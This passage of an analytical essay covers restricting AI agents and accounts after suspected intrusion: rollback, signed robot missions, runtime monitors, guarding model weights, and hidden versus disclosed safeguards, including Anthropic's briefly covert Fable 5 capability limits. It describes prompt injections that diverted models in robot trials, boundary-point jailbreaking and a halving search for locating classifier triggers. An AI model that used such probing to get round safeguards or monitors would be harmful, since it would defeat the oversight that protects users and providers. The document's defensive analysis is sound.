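Another test covered orders that the agent was authorised to place before the restriction began. Each permission has a version number, which goes up whenever the agent's authority changes. After version 2 took effect, the gateway rejected an order authorised under version 1, and the simulated broker never received it. The test presented the old order directly to the gateway, without a real queue or an outside broker. A new version number could not recall an order that a real broker had already accepted.

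### Work left half done

Suppose an agent is paying 40 suppliers when safe mode starts. It has completed 25 payments, sent one that the bank hasn't confirmed, and not yet sent the other 14.

The 14 waiting payments should stay in the queue until someone authorises them again under the new restrictions. The system should check with the bank whether the unconfirmed payment went through before retrying it, because a retry could pay the supplier twice. A unique reference on each payment helps prevent this, provided the bank ignores duplicates. Someone should also review the 25 completed payments. If one went to a thief, the company can only attempt a compensating action, such as asking the bank to recover the money, and that may fail.

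Designers can reduce the problem by separating preparation from execution. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends dry runs, staged execution and compensating actions for anything that goes wrong. The agent could prepare all 40 payments and leave their release to one final step. If safe mode started before that step, no supplier would have been paid and the company could resume later.

Another method is to return to an earlier state. Lin and colleagues built a system that saves checkpoints as the agent works and goes back to one when it confirms that an instruction was injected. This can restore damaged files and remove the injected text from the agent's memory, but it can't unsend an email, and it discards any legitimate work done since the checkpoint. If the injected text arrived before the checkpoint, it will still be there after the rollback.

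Stopping an agent partway through a task can do more damage than letting it finish. An agent reorganising a database, for example, may have deleted an old table but not yet written the new one. The designer should identify such steps in advance and have ordinary, tested code either complete or reverse them. That code needs its own credentials, because safe mode removes the agent's. The list of steps allowed to finish should be short, because an intruder may have started the work. If an intruder started a bulk export of customer records, completing it would give them the remaining records.

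### Emergency actions for robots

A robot that loses its permissions partway through a task may be moving, carrying something or gripping someone's arm. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) addresses this problem in a design for robots whose plans come from a language model.

AuthGuard-R checks a robot's plans against a mission that an authorised operator digitally signs before the robot starts. The mission lists the permitted actions, objects, places, limits and expiry time. For example, a hospital robot might be sent to take a medicine package to Station 101. On the way, its camera picks up a notice that the station is closed and packages should go to Station 103. The model changes the plan, and an ordinary safety check approves the new route because the robot won't hit anything. AuthGuard-R rejects the new destination because it doesn't match the signed mission. The robot can go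 to Station 103 only under a newly signed mission.

The design fails closed for mission actions, so the robot can't continue its mission if a signature is invalid, the mission has expired or the checking software reports an error. It can still take a small set of emergency actions authorised in advance under a separate policy, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help.

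Chepuri and Srivastava tested the mission check but report no test of the emergency set. In 240 trials, they planted instructions intended to divert Claude Haiku 4.5 or Qwen2.5 7B, an openly available model. Claude proposed an unauthorised action in 23 of its 120 trials and Qwen in 86 of its 120. AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 of these actions. In a separate test with 11 hand-made attacks and seven legitimate actions, a safety check alone let every attack through, while the combined system blocked all the attacks and accepted all the legitimate actions.

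The software compared each action with an explicit list, which makes a perfect score less surprising. Seven legitimate actions are too few to show that wrongful rejections are rare. Even if they were a random sample, the result would be consistent with a true wrongful rejection rate of up to about a third. All the tests used symbolic descriptions of actions, and trials in a full simulator or with robot control software remain future work.

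The most useful result may be a failure in an early run, when an attack led the model to propose returning to base and AuthGuard-R accepted the action. The operator had meant to allow this only when the battery was low, but the signed mission omitted that condition. After Chepuri and Srivastava added it, AuthGuard-R rejected the same action. Returning to a safe position is also one of the proposed emergency actions, so an attacker could use a false emergency to keep a robot from its work. Even stopping can be dangerous if the robot is blocking the door of an operating theatre.

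### Handing over while recovery is still possible

Engineers who work on aircraft and other physical systems have a general method for deciding when to take control away. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with an F-16 whose student pilot lost consciousness in a turn in May 2016. The jet dropped from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while the instructor called three times over the radio. An automatic system then detected that the jet was about to crash, levelled the wings and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

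This is runtime assurance. A common form is the Simplex architecture, in which a capable but unproven controller normally runs the system and a monitor hands over to a much simpler backup when necessary. Engineers only have to verify the monitor and the backup, so the main controller can be a person or a neural network. The monitor also doesn't have to identify the cause of the main controller's failure. The F-16's system would have pulled up whether the pilot was unconscious, distracted or malicious.

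The monitor must act before anything has visibly gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. It hasn't crashed, but no braking system can stop it in time. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on self-driving vehicles, uses the term "recovery region" for the states from which the backup can always keep the system safe. The monitor must hand control to the backup at the edge of that region.

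The monitor checks only at intervals, so it also needs a safety margin. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains that designers often calculate this margin from the fastest possible rate of change and the time between checks. The same method works for spending. Suppose an agent must never spend more than $5,000 and can spend at most $200 a minute, and the monitor checks every five minutes. The agent could spend $1,000 between checks, so the monitor must intervene once spending reaches $4,000. If the handover takes another minute, the threshold falls to $3,800. Without a rate limit, no threshold above zero would be safe, which is a good reason to keep rate limits even when nobody suspects an intruder.

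Most of what an office agent does is harder to describe this way. An email can go from harmless draft to permanent leak in a fraction of a second, which leaves a monitor no time to act. The system has to either check the email before the agent sends it or delay its delivery. If outgoing mail is held for ten minutes, a detector that needs five minutes can still stop it.

Slow monitoring can make a sound response useless. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. The threat in the study is the company's own coding agents, not an outside intruder, and one weakness is a 30-minute monitoring delay. An agent that calls a tool every five seconds could make 360 calls in that time. Changing the agent's permissions takes far less time. In a benchmark of Shajari's software,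 recalculating an agent's authority took less than four millionths of a second, excluding network delays and the time needed to gather evidence. Designers who want a faster safe mode should therefore start by speeding up detection.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still recommends Simplex for machines that learn, because tests before deployment can't cover every situation such a machine will meet. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) applies a related idea to changes that AI agents propose to cloud systems, but the method's judgement of whether a change is a mistake remains probabilistic. Nobody can calculate whether a proposed change is what the owner wanted as reliably as engineers can calculate a car's braking distance.

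The guarantee also depends on the monitor and the backup running correctly, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out, so a designer has to plan separately for faults in those parts.

### Intruders near the model weights

Limiting outbound bandwidth gives a provider more time to stop an intruder from copying a model's weights. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying one terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes, so a monitor with a 30-minute delay would be too late. If outbound traffic is limited to 100 megabits per second, the copy takes about 22 hours, and the intruder has roughly 2% of the weights after 30 minutes. Carlucci and colleagues include limits on outbound traffic among the protections they assume for their generic company, along with rules that require more than one person to approve access to the weights.

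Cutting all outbound traffic is quick and reversible, but it also stops a model from sending answers to customers. *SoK* recommends blocking all outbound traffic from agents by default and allowing only approved destinations through a proxy. A provider could apply the same rule to its model servers, letting them reach only the gateway that delivers answers. In safe mode, it could reduce the traffic allowed through that gateway or close it, though closing it would interrupt service for every customer the servers support. Network equipment that the servers can't control should enforce these limits.

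Withholding decryption keys is another reversible step. Providers can store weights in encrypted form and release the key only to machines that pass an integrity check. In safe mode, the key service would stop releasing keys to any machine until, say, two named people had approved it. This prevents an intruder from starting new machines with the model or reading a stolen encrypted file. It doesn't protect machines that have already loaded the model, because a network encrypted in storage can still expose its parameters while it runs, as Oesch and colleagues note. The provider may also have to isolate those machines, which preserves the contents of their memory for investigators, or shut them down, which erases it.

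Erasing a key can permanently destroy access to the model if the provider has no other copy of the key, so a false alarm could destroy the model as effectively as an attacker could. If the provider has another copy somewhere safe, erasure is only a slow and expensive form of sealing. Erasure also doesn't protect weights that the intruder has already decrypted and copied.

Under the cost rule, erasing keys requires much stronger evidence of an intrusion than cutting outbound traffic does. Suppose a theft would cause $500 million of harm, and cutting traffic would avert 80% of it at a cost of $2 million, whether or not the alarm is real. The cut is worthwhile if the probability of an intrusion exceeds 0.5%. If erasing the keys as well would avert another 15% of the harm and cost $50 million in rebuilding, it is worthwhile only above about 67%. These figures are invented, but the pattern is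 likely to hold because the reversible step comes first and leaves less harm for erasure to prevent. Cutting traffic first also gives investigators time to find out whether the alarm is real.

An automatic trigger can therefore reasonably cut traffic and seal keys, but erasure should usually wait for a decision by people with clear authority. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents they examined named a person or body that could expand a deployment, but none that could pause or restrict it. Companies may have assigned that power internally, but they should confirm this before an intrusion happens.

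The case for automatic erasure is stronger when an attacker physically holds the device, as with a captured drone. The owner can't shut that attacker out by cutting a connection, and waiting for a committee to approve erasure may give the attacker time to extract the model. Some chips for such devices can erase their keys automatically when they detect tampering, according to Oesch and colleagues, though an attacker could set off the alarm on purpose. Losing one drone's copy of a model to a false alarm may be acceptable if the owner has others, but using the same mechanism on a server that holds the only key would be reckless.

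## Telling users or restricting them silently

Users will soon notice if their assistant can no longer send email, but they may not notice that a weaker model is answering them, so the provider has to decide whether to announce a restriction. A restriction is visible if the provider tells the user about it, and hidden if the system seems to work normally while giving worse answers or withholding some of its abilities. Monitoring an account without telling the user is not a hidden restriction, because the user still gets the normal service.

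### The case for hiding a restriction

A visible block lets an attacker work out what triggers it. Suppose a classifier reacts to a single phrase in a document of 1,000 phrases. The attacker can submit half the document, see whether the provider blocks it, and keep halving the part that contains the phrase. This finds the phrase in about ten attempts.

Software can search for subtler boundaries in a similar way. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay on the episode described below, cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a method that the UK's AI Security Institute published. The method repeatedly alters prompts according to whether a classifier flags them, and it found general-purpose jailbreaks against Anthropic's constitutional classifiers.

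A hidden restriction makes each attempt much less informative to an attacker. Suppose normal answers to a programming task pass the attacker's tests 60% of the time, and weakened answers pass 40% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the attacker would need to run each of two wordings about 100 times, for a total of about 200 requests. With a visible block, the attacker would learn the same thing from one or two requests.

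Hiding a restriction may also benefit legitimate users, because the provider can restrict fewer of them. If attackers can find the boundary between allowed and blocked requests, the provider has to block many harmless requests close to the dangerous ones, so that attackers can't get a dangerous request through by slightly rewording it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, argues that this is why a visible safeguard needs a much larger "blast radius" than a hidden one.

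### What hiding costs legitimate users

People can't correct a mistake they don't know about. A user who sees a block can reword the request, try another model or complain. If the restriction is hidden, the user may spend an afternoon looking for a fault in their own code. mkotlikov points out in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that users can't tell whether an answer is poor because it was deliberately weakened or because the problem is hard, and that they pay full price for the weakened answer.

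Silent restrictions also make false positives harder for the provider to find, because user complaints are one of the main ways it learns about them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* says such complaints made Anthropic's earlier classifiers more precise. The essay also warns that a hidden restriction could grow without outsiders noticing, since users would see only that the model had become somewhat worse.

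Research is especially vulnerable to silent restrictions. Suppose a researcher has a model write code for two training methods, each of which would succeed in 60% of runs. If a hidden restriction affects 30% of the runs with the second method and cuts their success rate to 40%, that method will appear to succeed only 54% of the time. The researcher would then report a difference between the methods that was caused by the provider's classifier.

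Visible fallback lets testers score the tasks a model answers itself separately from those diverted to another model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. If the diversion had been hidden, the testers would have seen only the combined figure of 22.0%.

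Hidden restrictions can also create doubt among far more people than the provider restricts. Mowshowitz compares a hidden safeguard that affects 0.03% of requests with a visible one that affects 0.3%, and supposes that the hidden one makes people doubt the answers to 3% of requests. In a million requests, the hidden safeguard would restrict 300 and cast doubt on 30,000 answers, while the visible one would trigger 3,000 fallbacks. If each visible fallback cost a legitimate user $5, as in the earlier example, the total would be $15,000. Hiding would then be worse if each doubtful answer cost more than 50 cents in extra checking. The 3% is a guess, but even a little doubt per answer can outweigh the benefit of restricting fewer requests.

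Secrecy may also be least effective against the attackers who matter most. Unlike most individual users, a well-funded laboratory can afford 200 runs to find out whether a model has been restricted. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* makes roughly this argument about Chinese developers. Another replies that an outsider who has never seen the model at full strength may struggle to recognise a weakened version. That objection is fair for open-ended research, but an attacker who can test the results, for example by timing a program, can detect the weakening much more easily.

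Mowshowitz adds that every AI company already uses training to inhibit some answers in ways users can't see. But those limits are mostly the same for everyone, so outside testers can measure them and warn others. A hidden trigger changes the model only for some requests, so a good test result does not show that the next answer will be equally good.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic tried a hidden restriction targeting work on developing frontier language models and abandoned it in about a day. The restriction was unrelated to detecting intruders.

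Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. In its launch post, the company listed three areas in which classifiers would send requests to Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. It promised to tell users each time this happened. A fourth area appeared only on page 13 of the 319-page system card. Anthropic has since rewritten that passage, but Willison (2026) quotes the original in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

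Anthropic announced that it would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at frontier model development. Its examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems for training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. Unlike the other safeguards, these limits would "not be visible to the user", and Fable would not fall back to another model. Anthropic would instead alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity with steering vectors, or make small changes to the model's weights. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

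Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting this work. It feared speeding up other developers whose models might be as dangerous as its own but less well guarded. It also wanted a safeguard that would work against those most willing to break its terms of service, which already prohibited using Claude to build competing models.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports several of the objections that began within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering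 everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that the policy would slow AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

Howard and Neyshabur objected mainly to the restriction itself, and would have been angry even if Anthropic had announced every case. Lambert objected more to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use its visible cybersecurity and biology filters, but asked why it had not built a similar visible filter for AI research. Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user "categorically misaligned".

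The policy also affected AI safety researchers, although Anthropic had presented it as a safety measure. Much of their work resembles frontier model development because it also involves training models and studying how they work inside. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that almost none of the author's friends in the field could tell whether their research would trigger the safeguard, and that this made them reluctant to use Fable at all.

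Anthropic reversed the policy late on Wednesday 10 June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. The company told WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff", as quoted in Willison's (2026) *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

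Willison also quotes Anthropic's explanation on its ClaudeDevs account. The company said that attackers can probe visible safeguards, so these must be robust, and building them takes time. Anthropic wanted to release Fable quickly, and it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly and expect very few false positives. It still concluded that users should be able to see which safeguards apply and why.

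This explanation is plausible, but it suggests that secrecy was partly a substitute for a finished classifier. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* asks why, if hiding safeguards makes them more robust, Anthropic did not hide those for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse seems more dangerous. Anthropic probably left them visible because it had worked on those classifiers for longer and trusted them to withstand probing.

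Weakening a model while it runs can also cause technical problems. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures. Anthropic says the released version did not increase the signs of distress that had accompanied those failures. Sending a request to an older model avoids such side effects because the provider has already tested that model as a whole.

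The reversal made targeting less precise, at least at first. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. In the comments on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, one user describes being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. Opus 4.8's work was good enough that the user would not have noticed the change without being told. By September, however, Anthropic listed frontier model development among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. It gives no figures, but a few months' work seems to have produced a visible safeguard with few false positives.

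Anthropic kept the restriction itself. It told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the safeguards also protect the lead of the US and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs on them (*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, 2026). Willison would have preferred the company to drop this category of refusals. Lambert praised the quick change but said it did not fully restore trust.

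A provider that stands to gain from a restriction has a particularly strong reason to disclose it. Anthropic profits if its competitors' research slows, and outsiders had no way to check the 0.03% figure. As mkotlikov notes, the figure also covers all the traffic that the safeguard affects, so it does not reveal what share of those restrictions are mistakes.

### When the user may be an intruder

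The Fable 5 episode is good evidence of how paying customers react to hidden limits on their own work. It is weaker evidence about stolen accounts, because a provider owes a thief no explanation. Telling a thief about a restriction may also prompt them to hurry to copy whatever they can still access, or to switch to another stolen key.

But the owner may be using the same key. If the provider secretly weakens every answer, the owner's product will give its customers worse answers, and the owner won't know why. The suspicion may also be wrong. In the earlier example, more than half of the sessions that failed both checks were legitimate, and a hidden restriction would cause those users all the same problems.

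The provider should send the owner a full account through a separate channel and show only a short, neutral notice in the session. That channel must use contact details the owner registered before the suspicious login, because a thief may have changed the email address or phone number since. Email is also a poor choice if the suspect session belongs to an assistant that can read and delete the owner's mail.

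Restricting a session silently for a short time can still be reasonable. If the system holds outgoing mail for ten minutes, for example, staff can phone the owner before the thief learns that anything is wrong. The silence is safe only if the system has already blocked the most harmful actions, and it should end automatically. Giving false or deliberately poor answers in the meantime would add little protection and could mislead the owner if the alarm is mistaken.

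When text planted in an email or web page hijacks an agent, the provider can tell the user plainly what happened and which email or page contained the instructions, because the outsider who planted them usually can't see the user's screen. The application should display this warning itself rather than rely on the agent, since the planted text may cause the agent to leave the warning out or change it.

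### Disclosing part of the reason

A provider can announce a restriction without explaining exactly how to avoid it. A refusal from Claude's API normally includes a category and a short explanation. In the example in Anthropic's developer guide, the explanation is only that the request "could enable cyber harm", without the phrase that triggered the classifier or the score. The category is enough for an honest developer to choose between changing the prompt, using another model and applying for a verification programme. However, some refusals fit no named category and come with no explanation.

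Withholding the rule doesn't prevent the halving search described earlier, because the attacker only needs to know whether a request was blocked. To slow that search, the provider has to limit the number of attempts or make each one less informative. For example, if one flagged request moves the rest of a conversation to a weaker model, the attacker has to start a new conversation to test again. This switch does little to slow testing in Anthropic's apps, because users can switch back at once.

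After an unusual login, the provider can withhold the device, time and location until the owner has proved their identity, because a thief could use these details to learn which signal to avoid next time. If the provider suspects prohibited use, it can withhold details until a person has reviewed the flag. The user still needs to know immediately that a restriction exists, what it affects and how to challenge it. The provider should also set a deadline for releasing the rest, such as three working days, so that the delay does not become permanent.

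### Charging for blocked requests

Anthropic makes some probing more expensive by charging for requests that its classifiers block before the model writes anything. These blocks were free when Fable 5 launched, according to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026). By September, Anthropic was charging for them in three categories: biology, frontier model development, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It says the charges are meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that it chose these categories because false positives are rarest there. Cybersecurity blocks at this stage remain free.

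The customer pays only for the text sent to the model, since there is no answer to charge for. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a request of 2,000 tokens costs two cents. An automated search of 100,000 such requests would cost $2,000, which might deter a hobbyist but not a large company or a government. It would not deter someone using a stolen key, because the key's owner gets the bill.

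A person blocked by mistake pays almost nothing for one short request, but more in a long conversation, because the program resends the earlier text at each turn. Each block in a 200,000-token conversation would cost $2 before any discount for cached text. An agent blocked 20 times overnight would add $40 to the bill, plus the price of any answers from a fallback model. A user who rewords a blocked request, as Anthropic suggests, may also pay for each failed attempt.

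Charging for blocked requests therefore makes most sense where false positives are rare and attackers need many attempts. It also gives the provider a little income from its own mistakes, which weakens its incentive to fix them. A provider that charges should refund requests it later finds it blocked by mistake, which Anthropic's fallback credit doesn't cover.

A charge is harder to justify when the customer can't see what caused it. *Issue*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro adds a hidden safety instruction to some prompts and writes a refusal, and that Google charges for all of the text, including the instruction. According to the post, the response isn't marked as a safety refusal, so a program could not count such cases or dispute the charges. This is only one customer's account, but it shows why a bill should list blocked requests separately.

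### A model notice

Suppose the company assistant from the earlier example enters safe mode because someone logged in from an unfamiliar laptop and network and then tried to share a client folder. The company sends a text to the phone the employee registered when they joined, asking them to call the security desk. The text gives the time of the login, the type of device and the name of the folder.

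The session shows the notice below, which the thief may be reading. For suspected prohibited use, the first line would name the subject area instead, and the notice would suggest a permitted alternative.

| Wording | Reason |
|---|---|
| "We have limited this account to protect it." | The user learns that a restriction exists and that it concerns account security. A thief does not learn that the new laptop and the shared folder triggered it |
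| "This step is automatic and does not mean you have done anything wrong." | Many people who see the notice will be innocent, and nobody has checked the suspicion yet |
| "You cannot open sensitive files or send anything outside the company. Other functions work normally." | The employee can plan the rest of the day and does not have to wonder what else has changed |
| "Your answers still come from the model you selected." | The employee can trust the results. If the company had switched models, this line would name the replacement |
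| "We have not shared the folder. Your request is saved." | The employee won't assume that the client has the files |
| "To restore access, call the security desk on the number in the staff directory." | Staff can check the caller's identity outside the session. The notice contains no link or phone number, so employees learn to distrust fake notices that do |
| "We will review this by 5 p.m. today, even if you do not call." | A false alarm will not last indefinitely because the employee missed the message |
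| "Reference: 48213." | Staff can find the right event quickly, and the number reveals nothing about the trigger |

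## How often legitimate users are restricted by mistake

Published figures do not show how often AI providers restrict legitimate users by mistake. Anthropic publishes counts of banned accounts and successful appeals, and a little information on how often Claude Fable 5 falls back to a weaker model. OpenAI's users have posted complaints, but nobody has published a total. Most of this evidence concerns prohibited use rather than unauthorised access. The clearest case involving suspected intruders is a wave of lockouts at Microsoft in 2025, which did not involve an AI model.

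### Bans and appeals at Anthropic

Bans are the only restriction for which Anthropic regularly publishes the number of reversals, although a permanent ban is not a safe mode. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for January to June 2026. For July to December 2025, Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans. The last three rows of the table are calculated from these figures.

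| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1,450,000 | 11,400,000 |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Overturned bans | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

The 0.37% is closer to the share of bans that were mistaken, though it includes only mistakes for which a reviewer accepted an appeal. It is not a false-positive rate, which is the share of legitimate users whom the provider restricts. Calculating that rate would require the number of legitimate accounts, which Anthropic's hub does not give.

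Few banned users appeal, so the number of mistaken bans could be much higher than the number overturned on appeal. If every innocent person appealed and the reviewers were always right, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 accounts in the first half of 2026. If the people who did not appeal were innocent as often as those who did, it wrongly banned about 1.2 million. For a hypothetical service with 50 million legitimate accounts, those numbers would mean false-positive rates of 0.08% and 2.4%.

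The higher estimate is probably too high, because someone who opens thousands of accounts to resell access has little reason to appeal each ban, whereas an innocent customer may want to recover months of work. But an innocent person with a free account might switch to a competitor instead of appealing.

Anthropic also bans accounts for many reasons, including breaches of its usage policy, its consumer and commercial terms, and its Supported Region Policy, which limits where people may use its products. The hub does not break down the bans by cause or show how many were automatic. If Anthropic removed a network of 20,000 fraudulent accounts, the share of overturned bans would fall even though its treatment of legitimate users had not improved.

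The appeals in one period may also concern bans from an earlier one. For example, a person banned in late June may not appeal until July, so if bans were rising quickly towards the end of June, many of the resulting appeals would be missing from the figures for the first half of the year.

Between the two periods, bans rose about eightfold and overturned bans about 25-fold. This could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes per ban, or that its reviewers became more thorough or more lenient. A low success rate on appeal doesn't necessarily mean few bans were mistaken, because a company that rejected every appeal would appear to have made no mistakes.

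Anthropic could learn much more by reviewing a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed. If careful reviewers found 20 mistakes in a sample of 1,000, the estimated share of mistaken bans would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%.

### Fable 5 and the biology classifier

According to an early figure, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. The rest included fallbacks that Anthropic intended as well as mistaken ones, so the share of sessions with a mistaken fallback was below 5% and could be much lower.

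An average over all sessions can also hide a severe effect on a small group. Suppose 2% of sessions concern biology, and all of these fall back to a weaker model while no others do. The overall fallback rate would be only 2%, even though biologists could not use the stronger model for biology at all.

When Fable 5 launched, its classifier blocked almost all requests from biology users. Anthropic says it knew this would cause many false positives. It had found in its assessments that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they could not find elsewhere. It was also hard to separate weapons work from legitimate research. For example, scientists grow dangerous pathogens to make live vaccines, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

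Anthropic chose to release Fable 5 with a very broad classifier and refine it later, because it estimated that waiting for a more precise one would delay the model by weeks or months for everyone. People in other fields got the model sooner, but the mistaken restrictions fell mostly on people with biology questions, including patients trying to understand lab results and students learning basic biology as well as professional researchers.

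Anthropic announced an improved classifier on 7 August 2026, about two months after the launch. The company had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules for what to block and what to allow, and described harmless uses in more detail. After consulting internal and external experts, it produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

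The 85% reduction is relative to the number of biology fallbacks before the update. Anthropic did not publish that number or the share of biology questions that still caused a fallback, so fallbacks could have fallen from 80% of biology questions to 12%, or from 20% to 3%.

Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but it omits the most important figure, which is how the rate of missed harmful requests changed between versions. Suppose the old classifier caused 10,000 fallbacks a week, 1,000 of them intended and 9,000 mistaken, and the new one causes 1,500. Anthropic would report the same 85% reduction whether the new classifier kept all 1,000 intended fallbacks, leaving 500 mistaken ones, or missed 50 harmful requests that the old one caught, leaving 550.

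A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error, so the update did not necessarily make Fable 5 less safe. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at distinguishing harmless questions from dual-use ones. But outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from that improvement and how much from accepting more risk.

The update also did little for many professional biologists, partly because Anthropic defines a false positive more narrowly than they might. Anthropic counts a false positive only when the classifier fires on content outside the scope of its rules. Virology, toxicology and molecular design are within that scope, so when a vaccine researcher's request falls back, the classifier has worked as intended, even though a legitimate user can't use the model. A provider could therefore eliminate every false positive under its own definition and still restrict many legitimate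 researchers.

### Codex users rerouted in February 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI's monitors were rerouting suspicious cybersecurity work from GPT-5.3-Codex to the weaker GPT-5.2. On 12 February, a paying user noticed that Codex had become much slower during the afternoon and felt different, so they turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. They posted the log on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). Another user later commented in the thread that the rerouting came back even after they had verified their identity with OpenAI.

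OpenAI said at the time that the latest test version of its command-line program displayed a message about rerouting and that its other apps would do so within days. Until then, users of those apps had to infer the switch from slower or worse answers, or look for the model's name in the logs. According to a statement quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, developers using the API would instead get an error and temporarily lose access to the model if their suspicious traffic exceeded a threshold.

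The cause of the mistaken flags is uncertain. In a Hacker News thread started by usefulposter, a commenter who did not claim to speak for OpenAI wrote that a bug had flagged some users for cybersecurity abuse and that OpenAI appeared to have fixed it. OpenAI did not mention a bug in its own explanation, but said that legitimate activity "may occasionally be flagged" and that it was still adjusting its classifiers. A bug may have added to the mistakes that OpenAI already expected.

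OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people it wrongly rerouted. It said only that it expected its measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic", which refers to traffic rather than people and includes correct flags. Fortune (2026) reported in early March that Codex had more than 1.6 million weekly users, over three times as many as before the release. If OpenAI had wrongly rerouted one user in 1,000, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would have affected between about 500 and 1,600 people, depending on how many were using Codex that week.

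Mistaken flags continued after February. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, cites reports that users filed on Codex's GitHub page between February and April. One user was reorganising the code for an app's interface and had asked nothing about security. Another was preparing a machine-learning model for a competition, and a third was working on a video downloader that used the developer's own browser cookies. OpenAI staff told the first user that the report would help them tune the classifier. In July, Vaughan (2026) still described false positives, which clustered in particular kinds of software development.

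These reports show that the classifier flagged ordinary programming, but not how often. Users wrote them about their own work, and those who didn't notice a restriction were unlikely to report it. A few dozen complaints could come from a small problem that nearly everyone affected reported, or from a large one that most people mistook for ordinary slowness.

Some restrictions covered whole accounts, so a mistaken flag could also affect unrelated work. A developer flagged while working on a login page might get GPT-5.2 for the next task, such as changing the colour of a button. Unless they learned of the switch, they would not know to verify their identity. In usefulposter's thread, another commenter objected to paying for a model they had not chosen.

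### How one logging error locked out Microsoft customers

The Microsoft lockouts began when the company tried to protect customers. On 18 April 2025, Microsoft discovered that it had been recording some users' refresh tokens in its internal logs, which normally hold only information about the tokens. Refresh tokens keep users logged in, so anyone who copies one may be able to use the account. According to a statement quoted in Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), Microsoft corrected the logging and then invalidated the exposed tokens.

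On its own, this step would only have required users to log in again. But the process also generated false alerts in Entra ID Protection that the users' credentials might have leaked. Entra rates such alerts as high risk, and many organisations automatically block high-risk accounts, so the alerts locked users out.

The administrator who wrote the Office 365 IT Pros article was one of the people locked out. The administrator's logs show that a Microsoft process added an app called MACE Credential Revocation to the organisation's system at 05:00:42 UTC on Saturday 19 April. Less than two minutes later, the app cancelled the administrator's tokens. Entra listed the account as risky because of "leaked credentials", and the workplace chat program Teams refused the login. The administrator suspected a false alarm but reset the password anyway, which restored access.

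Other organisations had more accounts blocked. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025) quotes an administrator who had about half a dozen blocked. Those accounts had no suspicious logins or other warnings, and all of them required a second proof of identity. The users had little in common, which made a targeted attack unlikely. A person with this evidence might well have waited before blocking anyone, but the automatic rules blocked the accounts on the high-risk rating alone.

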